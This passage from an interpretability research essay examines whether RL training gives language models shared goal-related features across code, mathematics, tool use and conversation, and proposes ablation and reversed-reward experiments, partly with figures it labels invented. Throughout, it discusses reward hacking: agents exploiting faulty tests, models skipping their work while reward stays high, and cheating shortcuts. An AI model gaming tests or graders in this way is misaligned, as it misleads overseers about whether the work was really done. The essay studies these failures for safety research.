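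Removing all nine labelling features cut accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 trials. Because the test removed all nine labelling features together, the four common ones may have contributed little, but the sets clearly matter. The sets seem to help the model fetch information from earlier in the prompt, which would be useful whatever the model was trying to do.

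Tasks can also share a feature because their inputs overlap, as the inputs of two of Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment tests probably did. Or the feature can represent a persona that the model adopts across subjects, like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. The persona explanation comes closest to a shared goal because characters have aims, but a model can also carry a manner of speaking from medicine to car maintenance.

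Finally, the features may already have been shared across tasks before RL. Similarly, BLOOM developed grammar features shared across languages during pretraining, and Nadaf found persona directions that existed before any harmful training.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose a crosscoder has 16,384 features, and a researcher lists the 50 that grew most on code and the 50 that grew most on mathematics. If the lists were random and unrelated, the average number of features in common would be

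50 × 50 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.15

Finding 12 in common would then look like 80 times the chance level. But most features in a dictionary are rarely active, and a feature that is never active on either task can't get onto either list. If both lists come from the 200 most active features, the average is

50 × 50 ÷ 200 = 12.5

and about 95% of random pairs would share between 7 and 18. Finding 12 in common would then be entirely ordinary.

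The number of features two tasks would share by chance depends on the pool those features come from, which is often smaller than the full dictionary. In the models that Zhao and colleagues trained with GRPO, 57 features entered the 1,000 most active on mathematics and 34 did on code. Most of these features had probably ranked just below the top 1,000 already. If they all came from the next 200 places, the two groups would share almost ten features by chance, compared with about 0.03 if they were drawn at random from the full dictionary of 65,536.

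Chance is less likely to explain features that appear on many lists. Five random lists of 50 features from a pool of 200 would have, on average, only about 0.2 features common to all five, so chance alone is unlikely to have produced the 50 features that Shi and colleagues found on every benchmark.

The way they scored features might have produced a false increase, though. A crosscoder's encoder normally reads both models at once, but they scored each feature by passing each model's activations separately through that model's half of the encoder. Suppose both models represent a concept equally strongly, but the crosscoder has learned to take 4 units of the feature's activation from the RL model and 1 from the base model. The feature would score 4 for the RL model and 1 for the base model, so RL would seem to have strengthened it by 3. The same false increase would appear on every benchmark.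 Repeating the procedure with a crosscoder trained on two copies of the base model, as *Delta-Crosscoder* did in its null test, would show how often this happens.

The conclusion can depend on the choice of baseline. Tan and colleagues measured 82.8% for influence, which is far above the score of about 43% for random matrices of the same shape, but only 5.5 percentage points above the 77.3% expected from unrelated lists of the sizes they observed.

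Researchers also need to know how much overlap to expect when the task stays the same. When Du and colleagues trained on mathematics with two different RL algorithms, the two lists of most strengthened features overlapped by 0.28 (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either). If the lists were equally long, about 44% of the features on each were also on the other. So if a mathematics list and a code list of 50 features each had 20 in common, they would overlap nearly as much as the lists from two mathematics runs might.

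### What a goal-related feature would have to do

A coding agent may be pursuing the outcome "the tests pass". A feature for the topic of testing is active whenever the text is about tests, but a feature for this outcome should distinguish a plan that will make the tests pass from a nearly identical plan that won't, even before the model runs the tests.

A goal-related feature should also influence the model's choice of means. It should favour fixing the program if the agent can edit only the program, and changing the tests if the program is locked and the tests are open. Its effect on the next word will therefore vary widely. Hoang and colleagues removed individual features in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's scores for every possible next token. Few features pushed the scores in a consistent direction, and the effects were especially scattered for features involved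 in copying and following rules, where the right word depends on the prompt. A goal-related feature would probably have similarly scattered effects on words but consistent effects on outcomes. Researchers who test it should therefore score the outcomes the model produces as well as the words it writes.

This influence has to survive changes in wording, format and task. In one long RL run, Du and colleagues' model learned to skip its working on the training problems. Its average answer shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high, but it still wrote full solutions to problems from other sources. That looks like a habit tied to the training problems instead of a general aim of earning reward with little effort. (A model with such an aim might also skip its working only where it had memorised the answers, so the researchers would need familiar problems in a new format to tell the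 difference.)

Even in simple settings, it is hard to show that a representation guides action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies an agent moving through a grid towards a goal. The researchers moved either the goal or the agent, then copied the model's activations from the altered scene into the original one. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's next move in 456 attempts, but copying them at every layer always did. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers could predict from a model's activations how firmly it had settled on an action, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but could not reliably change the action by altering those activations. They caution that they tried only certain layers and directions, so the representation may still affect the action.

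No feature in the table meets all of these conditions. Wu and Tang reduced cheating in their models by removing the shortcut direction, but they tested this only on coding. The toxic persona feature affects replies on many subjects, but mostly single replies that gave the model nothing to pursue. Claude's feature for fake content affects whether the model sticks to its principles, but doesn't seem to steer the model towards any particular outcome.

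### Can internal measurements settle the question?

Some philosophers have argued that having a goal requires representing it internally, and Sen Sharma and colleagues cite this view as a reason to look inside models. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from a system's internals or from its behavior.

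Part of their argument concerns what counts as the goal. A mouse running towards cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and one can always add another condition. The goal may also depend partly on things outside the mouse. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow can find cheese without representing cheese. Different mechanisms can also produce the same goal-seeking behaviour, across systems or within one, so a probe that detects one mechanism may miss another.

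To support the last point, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained further classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but these did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Swapping two hidden units in a network changes its weights but not what it does, so it is hard to find a common property of separately trained networks by comparing their raw weights. Checkpoints from one RL run are much easier to compare because they descend from the same base model and keep most of its feature directions. Sorting points into two classes is also an odd example of pursuing a goal, because the network never has to choose between ways to achieve it.

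A better reply grants much of the philosophical point. Researchers can show that removing a feature stops a model from steering towards a stated outcome in a stated range of situations without establishing what the model really wants. Differences between candidate goals matter when they would lead to different behaviour, and researchers can build situations where they do. They can offer the mouse a yellow block to learn whether it is after cheese or yellow things, or give a coding agent faulty tests to learn whether it is after working programs or passing tests. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings.

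Their objection still matters for how researchers interpret a positive result. They cite work on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task instead of representing a particular goal. A language model could likewise have a feature for being nearly finished. That feature might be active on code, mathematics and tool use, and influence the model's next step in all three, without specifying any outcome.

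### An experiment that could separate the views

A good test would use RL to train copies of one instruction-tuned model on four kinds of task: code, mathematics, tool use and conversation. To set the rewards, a program would run the tests for code, compare final answers for mathematics and check the calls for tool use, while a reward model would score conversation. Researchers would train four copies on one task each and a fifth on all four. They would also need a copy trained with shuffled rewards, and repeats with several random seeds.

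They would then fit one dictionary to activations from every checkpoint, using tokens from both the prompts and the middle of answers. For each task, they would list the features that grew more than in the shuffled run, remove all of them from the model together, and measure the effect on all four tasks. They should test on new problems and, as a control, remove random features with similar activity. The table gives **invented** results for the jointly trained model, showing how many percentage points the score fell.

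| Features removed | Code | Mathematics | Tool use | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grew on code | 24 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Grew on mathematics | 8 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Grew on tool use | 7 | 2 | 26 | 2 |
| Grew on conversation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Random | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In this example, removing a task's own features lowers performance on it by 22.5 points on average, while removing another task's features lowers it by 3.5. Removing random features lowers it by 1.5, so the share of the effect that carries over to other tasks is (3.5 − 1.5) ÷ (22.5 − 1.5), or about 10%. Most of this carryover is among the three tasks that a program scores. This result would fit a reductionist view, or the view that there is one motivation for each kind of reward. If every entry in the first four rows were around 20, realists would have more evidence, but so would anyone who thinks the tasks depend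 on the same general skill.

To separate goals from skills, researchers should include some problems that offer the model a choice between equally easy options. For example, the prompt could contain both a proper fix for a program and a way to exploit a fault in the tests, and let the model choose. Researchers could then ask the model which option fixes the program. If removing a feature changes which option the model takes but not its answer to the question, the feature affects what the model pursues more than what it can do.

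Reversing the reward would provide another check. The model might see one working and one broken change to a program, and earn reward for choosing the broken one. It would still need to know which change works, whereas it could succeed by writing nonsense if any wrong answer earned reward. Features for judging programs should therefore survive the reversal. A feature that steers the model towards working programs should weaken or lose its influence, while one that steers it towards whatever the grader rewards should keep its role. This difference would help distinguish the two candidate goals.

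Rewarding bad choices might also bring out a villainous persona, as it seems to have done in o3-mini. Researchers could reduce this risk by telling the model that its task is to find the faulty program, but then the model might just be following the instruction. Running the experiment with and without that instruction would show how much the persona contributes.

A realist who expects a clean goal should predict that removing a small group of features will change the model's choices on all four tasks, while a reductionist should predict damage mostly to the original task. The realist should also expect the reversal to change what those few features promote without changing much else, while the reductionist should expect it to change many separate features. Both should say beforehand how large an effect they expect.

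Several studies from 2026 cover parts of this experiment. Du and colleagues used a single dictionary and removed one group of features on several tasks, and Zhao and colleagues used separate runs on mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues' earlier o3-mini runs resemble the reversed-reward condition, but they did not measure features in those runs.

Among training studies, Tan and colleagues come closest to addressing this question, with joint RL on mathematics, code and logic. They measured how much the three tasks depended on the same blocks and found 83.4% in the base model and 81.1% after RL, with standard errors of about 4 points, so joint training did not detectably increase this overlap. When they changed the training to reduce it to 68.9%, average accuracy rose slightly, from 40.4% to 41.7%. This is mild evidence against the idea that RL improves a model by concentrating its control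 in one place. But their measure doesn't separate skill at a task from pursuit of a goal, and because it covers whole blocks, it could easily miss a small group of goal-related features.

### Why neither result would be decisive

Even if the experiment found little sharing, the tasks might still share a goal that the dictionary split into several features, such as "the tests pass" for code and "the answer matches" for mathematics. The split can depend on the type of dictionary. For the same model and tasks, Hoang and colleagues found that the highest overlap between two tasks was 0.40 with one type and 0.13 with another. A dictionary can also miss a goal completely, as Anthropic suspects its SAE did with Claude's representation of a grader.

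Removing features can also understate their role. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant persona, avoids ablation because other features may carry the same information and the model can recompute it from another token. The study instead steers features in both directions, which can reveal effects that removal would hide, although steering pushes the model into states it might never reach by itself.

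A model might also have a goal without having a feature for it that stays active. As Sen Sharma and colleagues point out, a transformer can't pass a state along a long sequence of tokens without running out of layers. It would have to rebuild its goal repeatedly, either from earlier text or from its weights. If it did so only when making a decision, a feature for the goal would be active on few tokens and rank low in any average over tokens.

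Strong sharing would be ambiguous for different reasons. It could come from a skill, a format or a persona. Even a feature that passed the test of choosing between means would not settle the philosophical disagreement, because a reductionist could accept that one feature influences choices on four kinds of task and still say that "goal" is shorthand for what it does. But the two views would then lead to much the same predictions about the model, at least on tasks like those tested.

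A rough calculation shows how much each result should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that RL gave a model a unified objective, and expects a 70% chance of strong overlap if it did and a 40% chance if it didn't (these figures are also invented). Finding strong overlap should raise the reader's estimate to 64%, and finding weak overlap should lower it to 33%. The stricter result, in which removing a few features changes choices on all four tasks but leaves the skills intact, might have a 50% chance of appearing with a unified objective and a 5% chance without one. Finding it would raise the estimate from 50% to 91%, while failing to find it would lower the estimate only to 34%.
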